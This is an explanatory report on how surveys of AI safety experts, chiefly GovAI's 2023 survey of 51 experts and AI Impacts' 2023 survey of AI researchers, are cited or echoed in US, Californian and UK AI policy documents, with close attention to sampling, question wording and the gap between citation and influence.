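# How surveys of AI safety experts are cited in AI laws and policy debates

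## Expert surveys and the other ways expert opinion reaches lawmakers

Surveys of AI safety experts ask people who work on the risks of artificial intelligence what AI companies and governments should do. Since 2023, several research groups have run such surveys and offered the results to lawmakers as evidence. Lawmakers have some reason to be interested, because rules for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) often aim to prevent harms that have not happened yet, and expert judgement is a large part of the evidence about such harms.

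In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) reported that 98% of their respondents somewhat or strongly agreed that leading AI companies should commission third-party audits of their models. The staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) wrote that an earlier state bill on frontier AI had aimed to prevent catastrophic harms "that many experts have warned of".

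The 98% figure comes from 51 people who answered a fixed question, out of 92 whom the researchers invited. The committee's phrase "many experts" has no number or footnote, so it could equally refer to a survey, an open letter, or a panel of appointed scientists.

### Surveys and polls

Organisers of a specialist survey choose people, usually a few dozen, because they work on AI safety or governance. They write the invitation list, called the sampling frame, by hand. A percentage from such a survey is the share of respondents who accepted a particular statement. Statisticians cannot extend this figure to all AI safety experts with a margin of error, because nobody keeps a register of them. Its worth depends on the list, and critics charge that organisers can manufacture a consensus by choosing whom to invite. Some surveys of hand-picked experts are larger. In 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations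 (CFR), an American think tank, asked 350 experts about the future of AI. Their top concerns included regulatory capture, in which companies gain power over the governments that should oversee them.

Organisers of a researcher survey invite people by a rule, such as everyone who published at certain conferences, rather than by personal choice. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, January 2024) reports a large survey of this kind by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. The team collected about 21,800 names of people who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one journal, and had working email addresses for 18,459 of them. In October 2023, 2,778 of those people answered, a response rate of 15%. The team offered each person $50, after a pilot showed that payment brought in many more answers, and kept the invitation vague so that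 people with strong views about AI risk would not be more likely to reply. They also looked for signs that people who answered differed from those who did not, and found none large enough to matter much.

Journalists and campaigners mostly focused on the answers about extinction. Every respondent was asked to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each was then asked one of three more direct questions, chosen at random, about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity.

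| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Future AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing it | 661 | 10% | 19% | 51% |
| Future AI advances causing it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14% | 41% |

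Extinction caused by losing control of AI is one kind of extinction from AI advances, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances of any kind. Yet respondents who got the narrower question gave higher probabilities than those who got the broader one. The same thing happened in the 2022 edition, where the medians were 10% for the narrower question and 5% for the broader one. Respondents were randomly assigned a wording, so the wording is the most plausible cause. Answers to other questions differed more. The aggregate forecast for the year in which machines would have an even chance of outperforming people was 2047 when the question asked about every task and 2116 when it asked about every occupation.

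Grace and colleagues concluded that researchers' forecasts are not a reliable guide to the truth but are worth having alongside other evidence. Their respondents know AI but, as far as anyone can tell, have no special skill at forecasting. Lobbyists could use the same survey to support different positions. Seventy per cent of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, 68% thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, and 55% attributed people's worries about AI risk largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of the research.

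Survey results also depend on who is asked. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compared their results with other surveys in a revised version of their paper, published under the same title in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025. In a 2022 survey, 36% of 327 computational linguists thought it plausible that decisions by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. In another, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, and 3% among AI experts. Together, these results are good evidence that concern about catastrophe extends well beyond a few campaigners, but weak evidence for any particular probability.

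These answers date from the autumn of 2023. The group had run earlier editions in 2016 and 2022. In January 2026 the AI Impacts blog listed a reanalysis of the 2023 answers and a guide to the survey's methods, but no later edition. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November on a new survey of AI researchers, more than half of whom favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This doesn't establish a swing in opinion since 2023, when 35% preferred slower progress and 38% preferred faster. The 2023 survey asked a different question, about which pace of global progress would make respondents most optimistic for humanity, and a comparison would also need two samples drawn in the same way.

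A public poll has a firmer statistical basis than either kind of expert survey, since the pollster draws a sample of voters or residents that should resemble the whole population. The percentage measures support, but it also depends on the question's wording. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compared five national polls from that year and found that between 55% and 77% of American adults, depending on the poll, thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), eight in ten adults thought the government should prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. A legislator can learn from such polls that a bill would be popular, but not whether an auditor could detect a dangerous capability in a model.

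### Letters, panels and consultations

The drafters of an open letter settle its text, and people sign because they agree with it, so the signatories are not a survey sample. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. That is a large number of insiders, and their names provide information that an anonymous survey cannot. But dividing 1,171 by the companies' total staff would not measure support, because employees who did not sign may have disagreed, been afraid to sign, or never seen the text.

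Legislative staff tend to describe everyone who signs a statement as an expert. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the 2023 statement on extinction risk from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, as the work of "several hundred AI experts", though the title in its footnote mentions "AI Experts and Public Figures". A clearer case is the committee's earlier analysis of SB 1047, the 2024 bill on frontier AI (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2024). It repeated a Senate committee's passage about the Asilomar principles, a set of 23 guidelines for AI from a 2017 conference. The passage lists "1,200 leading experts in the field of AI" among the endorsers. The footnote cites a page from the Future of Life Institute, which published the principles. The endorsements show that 1,200 people agreed with the principles,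 but not that each of them was a leading expert.

For an expert panel report, a government or other public body appoints experts to review the evidence and write up their conclusions. Nearly 100 experts from 30 countries worked on the International AI Safety Report of January 2025, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. California's Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned a smaller group after he vetoed SB 1047. Panels seldom produce percentages, but they can describe a disagreement and explain the reasons for it. The international panel, for instance, described an "evidence dilemma" in which rules made early, on thin evidence, may turn out useless, while waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared. Survey respondents could not have expressed that by choosing "somewhat agree". The weakness of panels is that the results depend on who appoints the members, just as the results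 of a specialist survey depend on who chooses the invitation list.

In a consultation, a government publishes a draft and invites comments from anyone. Respondents are self-selected, and companies with compliance departments have more time to respond than most. If 70% of responses favoured an audit rule, that figure would describe only the responses received, half of which could have come from one campaign group using a template letter. Officials learn more from the arguments and technical corrections than from the count.

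### Where a survey can enter a law

American bills may contain findings, in which the legislature declares certain facts, and EU laws begin with numbered recitals that explain the purpose of the articles that follow. Findings and recitals normally impose no duties, but courts and regulators read them when the operative text is unclear, so they would be the most prominent place to cite a survey. They are also the least likely place for one, because drafters keep them short and general.

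A better place to look for survey citations is a committee analysis, which staff write before a hearing to tell members what the bill does, who supports it, and what the evidence is. The September 2025 analysis of California's SB 53 has dozens of footnotes, including technical papers, newspaper stories and an essay by the chief executive of OpenAI, so staff were clearly willing to cite sources similar to expert surveys. Government policy papers play a similar role earlier, when officials are still deciding whether to legislate.

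The other routes run through people who are not drafting the law, or through politicians speaking for themselves. A company or charity may cite a survey in its response to a consultation, a witness may mention one in testimony, and a bill's backers may include one in a press statement. Official documents can contain such statements too, because staff reprint what advocates tell them. The SB 53 analysis, for example, contains a statement from the bill's author. Anyone who finds a survey cited in an official document has to check who made the statement.

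### Citation and resemblance

An official citation is a mention of a survey in a law, government paper, committee analysis or legislative report. The evidence for it is the passage itself, in the version that lawmakers had before them. The passage shows that somebody in the drafting process knew of the survey and thought it worth mentioning, but not that the survey changed the text. Officials can also cite a survey indirectly, by citing a panel report that cites it. In that case they relied on the panel and may never have seen the survey.

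An advocacy citation is a mention of a survey by a campaign group, company, sponsor or witness trying to influence the text of a law. The evidence for it is the letter, transcript or press release, with its date and addressee. The date matters because a press release issued after the final vote cannot have influenced it. Even a letter sent before the vote shows only what its author wanted lawmakers to believe.

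Claims that a survey influenced a law most often go wrong when the law requires something on the survey's list but no document connects the two. Third-party audits, for example, appear in both surveys and bills. SB 1047, as a committee proposed to amend it in June 2024, would have required them from January 2028. The survey's 98% figure had appeared thirteen months before the committee's hearing, so it could have influenced the bill. But Schuett and colleagues had compiled their list from what AI companies already did or planned and from proposals in earlier literature, and OpenAI had announced plans for such audits before the survey went out. The bill's drafters could have taken the idea from any of those sources. Showing that it came from the survey would require more specific evidence, such as a drafter's own account, a working paper that names the survey, or an unusual phrase that appears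 in both texts and nowhere earlier.

Finding no citation is also a result, but it holds only for the documents and versions that someone has read in full, including the footnotes. Bills change quickly; an earlier version of SB 53, for example, required independent audits from 2030, but legislators had removed that requirement by the September 2025 hearing to address opponents' objections.

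## The 2023 survey of 51 experts on safety practices

The 98% figure for third-party audits comes from a survey by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research organisation in Oxford. GovAI began in 2018 as part of the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and became independent in 2021. Seven of its researchers ran the survey between 26 April and 8 May 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. Governments were then starting to ask what to require of companies building such models.

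The survey was about "AGI labs", meaning organisations with the stated goal of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The researchers defined AGI as AI systems that reach or exceed human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. They also counted Microsoft and Meta as AGI labs, because both did similar research.

### The invitation list

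Schuett and colleagues drew up the list by first choosing sectors, which were AGI labs, academia, civil society (non-profits and think tanks), and a remainder that included government, consulting firms and other technology companies. They then picked organisations in each sector and people in each organisation, and finally added individuals who belonged to none of those organisations. They judged expertise by a person's publications and role, but also considered whether the person was likely to be available and willing to take part. That makes the response rate harder to interpret, since willing people are more likely to respond.

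GovAI invited 92 experts to take the survey and 51 responded, a rate of 55.4%. AI Impacts got 15% later that year from its much larger list of conference authors. GovAI's follow-up probably helped. The team sent a reminder, invited all 92 people to a one-hour online workshop on 5 May, reminded the 21 who attended to fill in the survey, and sent more emails in the last three days.

Twenty-five respondents said they worked at an AGI lab and 13 in academia. Seven chose "nonprofit organization" and six "think tank". One each chose "other tech company", "consulting firm" and "other", three preferred not to say, and nobody chose "government". Respondents could choose more than one sector, so the 51 people gave 57 answers. Schuett and colleagues reported the labs' share of the sample as 43.9%, which is 25 of the 57 answers. As a share of the 51 people it is 49%, so about half worked for the kind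 of company whose conduct they were judging.

Thirty-three respondents let the researchers publish their names. Eleven gave Google DeepMind as their affiliation and one gave Anthropic. None gave OpenAI, Microsoft or Meta, though some of the 18 unnamed respondents may have worked at those companies. The named group also included the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the philosopher Toby Ord, Jason Matheny of the RAND think tank, and Robert Trager of GovAI itself. They answered as individuals, not for their employers. The researchers collected names and opinions on separate forms, so nobody can match a published name to an answer.

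### The fifty statements

Each of the 50 statements was about something AGI labs should do. Schuett and colleagues drew on company practice, earlier literature, and discussions with experts and colleagues to write them. The statement on audits was "AGI labs should commission third-party model audits before deploying powerful models." It did not specify who would choose the auditor, what the auditor could see, or what would happen if the model failed the audit.

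Respondents could choose "strongly disagree", "somewhat disagree", "neither agree nor disagree", "somewhat agree", "strongly agree" or "I don't know". The researchers scored the first five answers from −2 to 2, so a mean of 1 corresponds to "somewhat agree". They counted "I don't know" in the percentages but not in the means. A statement can therefore have a fairly high mean even if a low percentage of respondents agreed with it, because many answered "I don't know".

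Everyone had to answer 30 of the statements. The other 20 were optional, and 36 to 39 people answered each one. The median respondent finished in 11 minutes, or about 13 seconds per statement for someone who answered all 50. That is enough time to give a settled opinion or a first reaction, but not to work through a difficult trade-off.

### Results

On average, 85.2% of those who answered a statement agreed with it and 4.6% disagreed. The mean score across all 50 statements was 1.39. For 49 of the statements, most respondents agreed, and for 28 of them, more than half agreed strongly.

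The table shows the five statements with the highest mean scores, the five with the lowest, and three others relevant to audits, the role of government or how well respondents understood the questions. Respondents not counted in a row's percentages neither agreed nor disagreed.

| What AGI labs should do | Answers | Agreed | Disagreed | Didn't know | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before deployment | 51 | 98.0% | 0% | 0% | 1.9 |
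| Test models for dangerous capabilities | 51 | 98.0% | 0% | 2.0% | 1.9 |
| Commission third-party model audits | 51 | 98.0% | 2.0% | 0% | 1.8 |
| Restrict how people can use powerful models | 51 | 98.0% | 0% | 0% | 1.8 |
| Commission external red teams | 51 | 98.0% | 2.0% | 0% | 1.8 |
| Commission third-party audits of their governance | 37 | 86.5% | 2.7% | 5.4% | 1.3 |
| Register large training runs with a state body | 51 | 78.4% | 9.8% | 3.9% | 1.1 |
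| Adopt an enterprise risk management framework | 51 | 56.9% | 5.9% | 25.5% | 1.0 |
| Notify a state body before deployment | 51 | 72.5% | 9.8% | 5.9% | 0.9 |
| Notify parties whom a model will harm | 36 | 55.6% | 5.6% | 22.2% | 0.9 |
| Let other labs' researchers scrutinise models | 39 | 59.0% | 15.4% | 17.9% | 0.7 |
| Avoid big jumps in capability | 37 | 56.8% | 16.2% | 10.8% | 0.6 |
| Notify other labs before deployment | 38 | 42.1% | 13.2% | 15.8% | 0.4 |

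Fifty of the 51 experts, or 98%, agreed with each of the top five statements. On audits, 43 agreed strongly, seven agreed somewhat and one disagreed somewhat. On red teaming, in which outsiders attack a model to find its flaws, one person disagreed strongly. Two more statements reached 98% agreement. One said that labs should monitor how people use their systems, and the other said that they should review research for possible harms before publishing it.

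Support was lower for auditing a company's governance than for auditing its models. The researchers thought this might be because fewer respondents knew what a governance audit was. A quarter of respondents didn't know whether labs should adopt enterprise risk management, which means managing all of an organisation's risks together. The researchers gave a similar explanation for this and admitted that they should have described the practice more accessibly. Many respondents evidently knew more about AI than about corporate risk control, which matters if a legislator wants to use their answers to design company obligations.

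Most respondents agreed with every statement except one, that labs should tell each other before deploying powerful models. Respondents may have thought this undesirable or merely unrealistic, but Schuett and colleagues didn't ask which. They suspected that labs were already doing it, because OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude came out on the same day, though they acknowledged this could be a coincidence.

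Registering training runs with a state body and notifying a state body before deployment both scored below the average for the list. The researchers guessed that respondents weren't sure which state body should handle registration. Still, 96% agreed that labs should report accidents and near misses to state bodies and other labs. A lawmaker who reads only the 98% figures would miss the weaker support for two of the measures that involve government directly.

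The paper's charts show 95% confidence intervals around the means, but these are not very informative for a hand-picked sample. The ranking of the statements is more useful because mostly the same people judged all of them under the same conditions.

### Lab staff, academics and civil society

Lab staff were the most favourable to the practices, averaging 1.54 across all statements, compared with 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academics. Schuett and colleagues reported that lab staff's scores were significantly higher than those of both other groups, and took this to suggest that people closer to the technology endorse the practices more.

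The significance test supports that conclusion less firmly than it seems to. The researchers used the Mann-Whitney U test, which compares every observation in one group with every observation in the other. If the test had compared people, the 25 lab staff and 13 academics would have formed 325 pairs, and the statistic could not have exceeded that number. The value in the paper is 325,295, so the test compared individual answers, dozens from each person. Answers from the same person tend to be related, and treating them as independent makes a difference look more certain than it is. The researchers did warn that significance tests can be "capricious" in groups this small.

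Differences between sectors were not significant on any single statement. On third-party model audits the groups were almost identical, at 1.80 for labs and 1.82 for each of the others. The largest gaps were on other statements. Lab staff scored 1.2 on letting researchers from rival labs scrutinise their models, while academics scored 0.3 and civil society 0.2. Lab staff scored lowest on notifying a state body before deployment, at 0.5, compared with 1.5 for academics and 1.0 for civil society. They were also less supportive than everyone else of pausing development when a model shows sufficiently dangerous capabilities (1.4 against 1.9).

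Lab staff seem to have been more comfortable with scrutiny by their peers than with duties towards government. That would fit their interests, but some of these averages are based on a dozen answers or fewer. The researchers also looked for groups of respondents with similar answers, but the groups they found overlapped too much to count as opposing camps.

### From company practice to law

Schuett and colleagues hoped that the results would serve as evidence in discussions about best practices. They described a simple model of how a safety measure becomes law:

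1. Companies experiment with different measures.
2. Best practices emerge.
3. Standards bodies draw on those practices.
4. Legislators write the standards into law.

They meant the survey mainly to help with the second step. Since the steps often happen at the same time, they thought it could also inform standards and laws directly.

The survey paper suggested that American regulators and legislators could use the findings to prioritize measures. In the EU, the findings could inform the debate on how the AI Act, then still a proposal, should treat general-purpose AI. The UK government could use them to draft the regulation it had announced in a white paper. The provisions the paper said drafters might take from the survey included a requirement to audit powerful systems before deployment.

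For standards, the researchers pointed to the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, an international standard on AI risk management (ISO/IEC 23894), and the work of CEN-CENELEC, two European standards organisations that were preparing standards for the AI Act. They were more specific here, noting that the draft Act's article on risk management did not explicitly mention an internal audit team, a chief risk officer or a board risk committee.

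Much of the survey's list of 50 safety practices came from companies, which is also where the four-step model starts. A practice that no lab had tried and no researcher had written about was unlikely to be included. After reading all 50, respondents suggested another 50, including independent safety advisory boards and mandatory standards for understanding how models work internally.

A bigger problem with using the survey in lawmaking is that its statements were about what labs should do, not whether the law should make them do it. Somebody could strongly agree that OpenAI should hire outside auditors and still oppose a statute requiring it, perhaps because there were too few competent auditors in 2023 or because a legal definition would soon be out of date. The survey gathered no opinions on such questions, which, in the researchers' own model, standards bodies and legislators deal with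 after best practices have emerged.

### "Broad Expert Consensus"

The paper has a modest title, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance: A survey of expert opinion*. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues summarised the results for a wider audience in a post on GovAI's website, dated 5 June 2023 and titled "New Survey: Broad Expert Consensus for Many AGI Safety and Governance Practices".

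The researchers had already written of a "broad consensus" in the paper's key findings, so the post's title made no new claim. But the emphasis in the post was different. They described support for the top practices as "overwhelming" and covered the limits of the sample in a sentence that refers readers to the paper. The post doesn't mention that the researchers thought their own wording had increased agreement.

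The post also gives 98% as both the share of respondents who agreed with each of the top practices and the share of practices, 49 out of 50, that a majority agreed with. A practice could count towards the second figure with only 55% support, so a reader who confuses the two could wrongly conclude that 98% of experts support the whole list.

Schuett and colleagues were more open about the survey's limits in the paper. They wrote that they had probably missed leading experts, that the list was likely biased towards people they knew, and that those who responded may have differed from those who didn't. They had also favoured people with a record in AGI safety and governance. They suggested that future surveys include safety engineers, social scientists who study technology, people from aviation or nuclear power, and more junior researchers. Even so, they described the sample as "authoritative".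 They were less worried about its small size, because the field was small and their 92 invitees included many of its leading figures. This is a reasonable defence of the sample size, but it doesn't address the likely bias towards people they knew.

The researchers suspected that the statements' abstract wording had produced more agreement than detailed wording would have. They called this "a feature, not a bug", since others could work out the details once the general idea had support. The statements did not specify when labs should adopt each practice, so one respondent may have been thinking of the coming year and another of the years just before AGI. One statement was softer than the rest: it was that labs should "strongly consider" releasing powerful models only through an interface that keeps the model on the company's own computers. The researchers also had no record of why respondents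 agreed or disagreed.

When asked what was holding back best practices, workshop participants mentioned the lack of criteria for evaluating models in audits and the lack of agreed definitions. They wanted research on how outsiders could examine models without exposing sensitive information, and on what a sound system of auditors would look like. Some proposed that a third party check whether labs kept to best practices. Some of the participants who described these gaps had also strongly agreed in the survey that labs should commission audits.

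### The survey in a federal submission

The survey soon appeared in a submission meant to influence US federal policy. In 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, asked for public comments on how to hold AI developers accountable. Thornton, Schuett and colleagues (2023) replied on 12 June, a week after the post, with *Response to the NTIA AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment*. Three of the four had also co-written the survey paper. The submission has GovAI's name in its title, but GovAI's summary page, *Response to the NTIA AI Accountability Policy*, carries a note that the views are the authors' own.

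They wrote in two footnotes that "98% of AI governance experts supported third party model audits". One footnote supports the argument that companies need external audits because their interests don't always match the public's. The other supports a recommendation that government should soon require third-party audits for developers of foundation models, the large general models on which other products are built. Neither footnote gives the number of respondents, but officials could find it in an appendix, where the authors reproduced the chart with the number of answers to each statement.

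The table compares four of their recommendations with the nearest statements in the survey.

| Recommendation to the US government | Nearest statement in the survey | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Require model and governance audits, before and after deployment | Labs should commission model audits before deployment, and audits of their governance | 98.0% (model), 86.5% (governance) |
| Have the authority to prevent deployment or pause training of sufficiently harmful models | Labs should pause development themselves if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities | 92.2% |
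| Support a secure research interface that gives trusted outsiders deeper access to models | Labs should give independent researchers access to deployed models through an ordinary programming interface | 84.3% |
| Require minimum cybersecurity standards | Labs should comply with information security standards | 78.4% |

In every row, the recommendation gives the government a role that the survey statement did not. The difference is largest for the power to stop training, because the respondents had agreed that a company should stop itself, and lab staff had been less supportive of even that. Many respondents might well have supported the government power too, but the survey doesn't show whether they did. The audit recommendation also covers audits after deployment, while the survey's statement on model audits was about audits before deployment. Thornton and colleagues cited the survey for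 the power to stop training without saying which result they meant.

In the appendix, the researchers also wrongly described the survey as one of expert opinion "at leading AI companies, academia and government". No respondent had reported working in government, and the description omits think tanks and non-profits, which together received 13 ticks. This was probably a slip, since they had included government among the sectors they considered. But it made the survey's results look less like the view of the AI safety field and more like one that officials shared.

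This is clearly an advocacy citation, though it openly links to the paper. It is not evidence that NTIA gave the survey any weight.

### Company practice since 2023

Companies have made much progress since 2023 on experiments, the first step of the researchers' model. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compares the published safety policies of 12 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Their common elements include capability thresholds, protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and safeguards at deployment. Each has a counterpart among GovAI's 50 statements, but many of those statements had already come from company practice.

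Independent audits have advanced less than one might expect from the 98% agreement. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* credited Anthropic with commitments to third-party audits but found that the leading companies' safety frameworks sometimes lacked "genuinely independent audits". The institute campaigns on AI risk and judges companies strictly. Even so, if nearly all the lab staff in GovAI's sample wanted audits in 2023 and their employers' frameworks could still lack independent ones three years later, staff agreement was a poor guide to what companies would do.

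### Newer surveys of specialists

Other groups have since surveyed specialists, usually with different questions. In 2024, researchers built partly on GovAI's survey and asked 76 experts which measures would reduce systemic risk, the EU AI Act's term for large-scale risk from the most capable general-purpose models. The Council on Foreign Relations' 2026 survey covered the future of AI more broadly.

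The recent survey with the most similar respondents comes from Australia. According to Cyber Daily's *Survey* (2026), the charity Good Ancestors polled 139 people with expertise in AI safety and policy in late 2025 about the country's new AI Safety Institute. Respondents were excited about the work it could do but worried that red tape would keep talented people away. Their answers could help a government set up an institute, but they don't update GovAI's figures on what companies should do.

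GovAI's numbers therefore still describe opinion in the spring of 2023, when no model more capable than GPT-4 had been publicly released. The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, obtained two generally favourable reviews of the paper. In *Unjournal evaluation of Towards best practices in AGI safety*, its organisers called for a follow-up survey with more careful sampling and question design.

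## UK government papers and parliamentary reports

The British government hosted the AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023, nearly six months after GovAI published its survey. In the week before the summit, officials published several papers on frontier AI. One listed safety practices that companies could adopt, and others discussed how serious the risks were. GovAI had suggested that the UK government use its results, so these papers are an obvious place to look for citations of the survey.

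### A menu of nine processes

The UK government published *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* on 27 October 2023. It had encouraged the leading AI companies to publish safety policies before the summit, and officials wrote this document to help readers understand and compare those policies. The document sorts safety practices into nine "processes".

| Process | What a company would do |
|---|---|
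| 1. Responsible capability scaling | Decide in advance how much risk to accept, and which safeguards each level of risk requires |
| 2. Model evaluations and red teaming | Test models for dangerous abilities, and let outsiders test them too |
| 3. Model reporting and information sharing | Give governments, other companies and the public information about models and their risks |
| 4. Security controls | Protect models, including their weights, from theft |
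| 5. Reporting structure for vulnerabilities | Give outsiders a way to report flaws |
| 6. Identifiers of AI-generated material | Research watermarks and other ways to recognise AI output |
| 7. Research on risks | Study the risks of AI and share the findings |
| 8. Preventing and monitoring misuse | Watch for harmful uses, filter requests and restrict suspicious users |
| 9. Data input controls and audits | Check training data for material that could make a model dangerous |

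Many leading companies had already made voluntary commitments to the US government in July 2023 that covered processes 2 to 7. Officials added the last two because they thought companies would probably have to do more. Process 1 is a framework for using the others. A company following it would define the risks it won't accept, such as a model that significantly increases cyberattacks, and specify which test results would indicate them, in terms that different observers would interpret the same way. It would then commit to particular safeguards at each threshold and prepare to stop if those safeguards weren't ready.

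Officials were careful to limit the document's authority. They called it "a potential menu for a very small number of AI organisations" and wrote that it "should not be read as government policy that must be enacted". They didn't recommend any particular combination of practices, left companies to judge which ones applied to them, and warned that some might prove infeasible or undesirable. GovAI had mainly hoped its survey would help best practices emerge, so citing it here would have been natural, though the citation would have supported advice rather than a legal duty.

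### Whose thinking was "leading"

Officials wrote that the document "consolidates leading thinking in AI safety" from research institutes, academics, companies and civil society groups they had worked with. They gave no percentages and didn't explain how they had decided whose thinking was leading. The main clue is the acknowledgements, which thank these contributors:

- the Ada Lovelace Institute
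- the Alan Turing Institute
- the Alignment Research Center
- the British Computer Society
- the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University
- GovAI
- the Centre for Long Term Resilience
- four academics from the University of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI
- the Future of Life Institute
- the RAND Corporation

The contributors commented on drafts, discussed research questions and suggested practices, but the acknowledgements don't list who did what. Officials also showed the document to the companies that were publishing safety policies.

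Some of the people the officials consulted were also in GovAI's survey. Robert Trager of GovAI and Jason Matheny of RAND are both among its named respondents. The Alignment Research Center had a team, later METR, that tested models for dangerous abilities, so it had practical knowledge of external evaluation and some interest in companies doing more of it. But the officials consulted more widely than GovAI in one respect, because they included the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Oxford ethicists, who are better known for work on the social and ethical effects of AI. GovAI had largely left out that field when it chose its experts.

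The government's list also does not indicate how much agreement there was on each practice, whereas GovAI's survey results show that respondents were almost unanimous about some practices and divided about others. If the Future of Life Institute had wanted a stronger measure and a company had objected, readers would see only the final wording.

### Five practices compared

The UK government's list of processes doesn't cite GovAI's survey. Two of its seven footnotes contain only an explanation of a term and a cross-reference. The others cite a review of algorithm auditing by British regulators, guidance on disclosing security flaws, an official review of bias in algorithms, two proposals for documenting datasets, and a paper on regulating frontier AI. The links in the body lead mostly to official guidance, much of it on security, and none leads to the survey.

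Officials cited the paper on regulating frontier AI for the point that some training data may give models dangerous abilities. Its lead author, Markus Anderljung of GovAI, was also one of the seven researchers who ran the survey. Since officials cited GovAI researchers' work where they thought it useful, the lack of a citation to the survey is slightly more significant. But their document has only seven footnotes in 45 pages, and they gave no source for most of the practices.

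The lists themselves have a lot in common. The table sets five practices beside the nearest statement in the survey.

| Practice | GovAI's survey, May 2023 | UK government, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party audits | Labs should commission third-party model audits before deploying powerful models | Companies allow independent outsiders to evaluate models throughout their life, especially before deployment |
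| Pausing | Labs should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities | Companies prepare to pause training, or reduce access, if a model reaches a risk threshold before the agreed safeguards are in place |
| Telling the government about a model | Labs should notify a state body before deployment | Companies inform the authorities when a model reaches a risk threshold, and again before deployment |
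| Reporting accidents | Labs should report accidents and near misses to state bodies and other labs | Companies report incidents and near misses to the authorities, and share some details with other companies |
| Monitoring use | Labs should monitor how people use their systems | Companies set up processes to identify and monitor misuse, and weigh the keeping of records against privacy |

On audits, the government's wording is weaker, because a company that allows evaluation could wait until somebody asks, whereas one that commissions an audit has to find an auditor and probably pay for it. The government was also writing mostly about tests of a model's abilities and behaviour. It separately mentioned "independent audits" as one way to check that a company was following its own scaling policy, and it suggested that outsiders audit training data as well.

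The government's text is far more detailed than GovAI's single sentence on audits. Officials wrote that evaluators should be independent, have enough time, and be able to fine-tune a model (train it further). They wanted evaluators to have access to versions without safety features, because users might bypass those features. They also wanted evaluators to test the other components of a finished product as well as the model, and to be able to discuss their results within limits that protect trade secrets and dangerous information.

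Some of these requests conflict with security, because an evaluator who downloads a model onto their own computer makes theft or a leak more likely. Officials suggested that, without adequate protection, evaluators should work only through an interface that keeps the model on the company's systems. For tests related to national security, they suggested a secure environment and officials with security clearance. They admitted that the market for third-party audits was "nascent" and predicted that it would grow as more companies adopted the practice.

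None of this detail could have come from the survey's results, and participants in GovAI's workshop had treated outside access to models as an unsolved problem. The officials probably got their answers from people who had tried to evaluate models or studied the problem closely. Several of the organisations they thanked fit that description.

The survey and the government's version differ on when a company should pause. GovAI's respondents agreed that a lab should stop when it finds a sufficiently dangerous capability. The government's version would let a company carry on with such a model as long as it had put the promised safeguards in place. Scaling policies generally work this way, and this version is much closer to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, than to the survey. The name "responsible capability scaling" is also similar, which suggests that a company's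 policy was the source.

Notifying a state body before deployment was among the less popular ideas in GovAI's survey, especially among lab staff, but officials devoted a lot of space to reporting information to government. They wanted companies to describe a model to the authorities and justify why training was safe enough before it began, then send updates during training and a fuller account at deployment. If officials had been using the survey to set priorities, they might have put less weight on reporting, or at least explained why they disagreed with the respondents. They may have emphasized it simply because governments want to know what companies are building.

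### What the overlap can show

The overlap shows that GovAI and the government were drawing on a shared set of ideas in 2023. The survey could also have influenced the government's list, since it came out more than five months earlier and GovAI commented on drafts or contributed in some other way. It's quite possible that someone at GovAI mentioned the results to an official.

But officials could have written nearly the same document without GovAI's survey, because the same ideas were available elsewhere. Companies had promised external testing, information sharing and security measures in July, and GovAI had compiled its own list partly from company practice. Reporting near misses is routine in aviation. The officials' suggestion that companies reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" comes from British health and safety law.

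The published document shows only that GovAI contributed as an organisation. Proof that the survey itself influenced it would have to come from drafts or officials' emails.

The experts surveyed and the British government both favour external scrutiny of models, but the survey and the government's list do not independently confirm each other. Officials had asked GovAI, RAND and the companies for their views, and GovAI had surveyed people from the same organisations, so some of the agreement comes from one group of people giving their views twice. An advocate who cites both could wrongly imply that two separate groups had reached the same conclusion.

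### How likely experts think a catastrophe is

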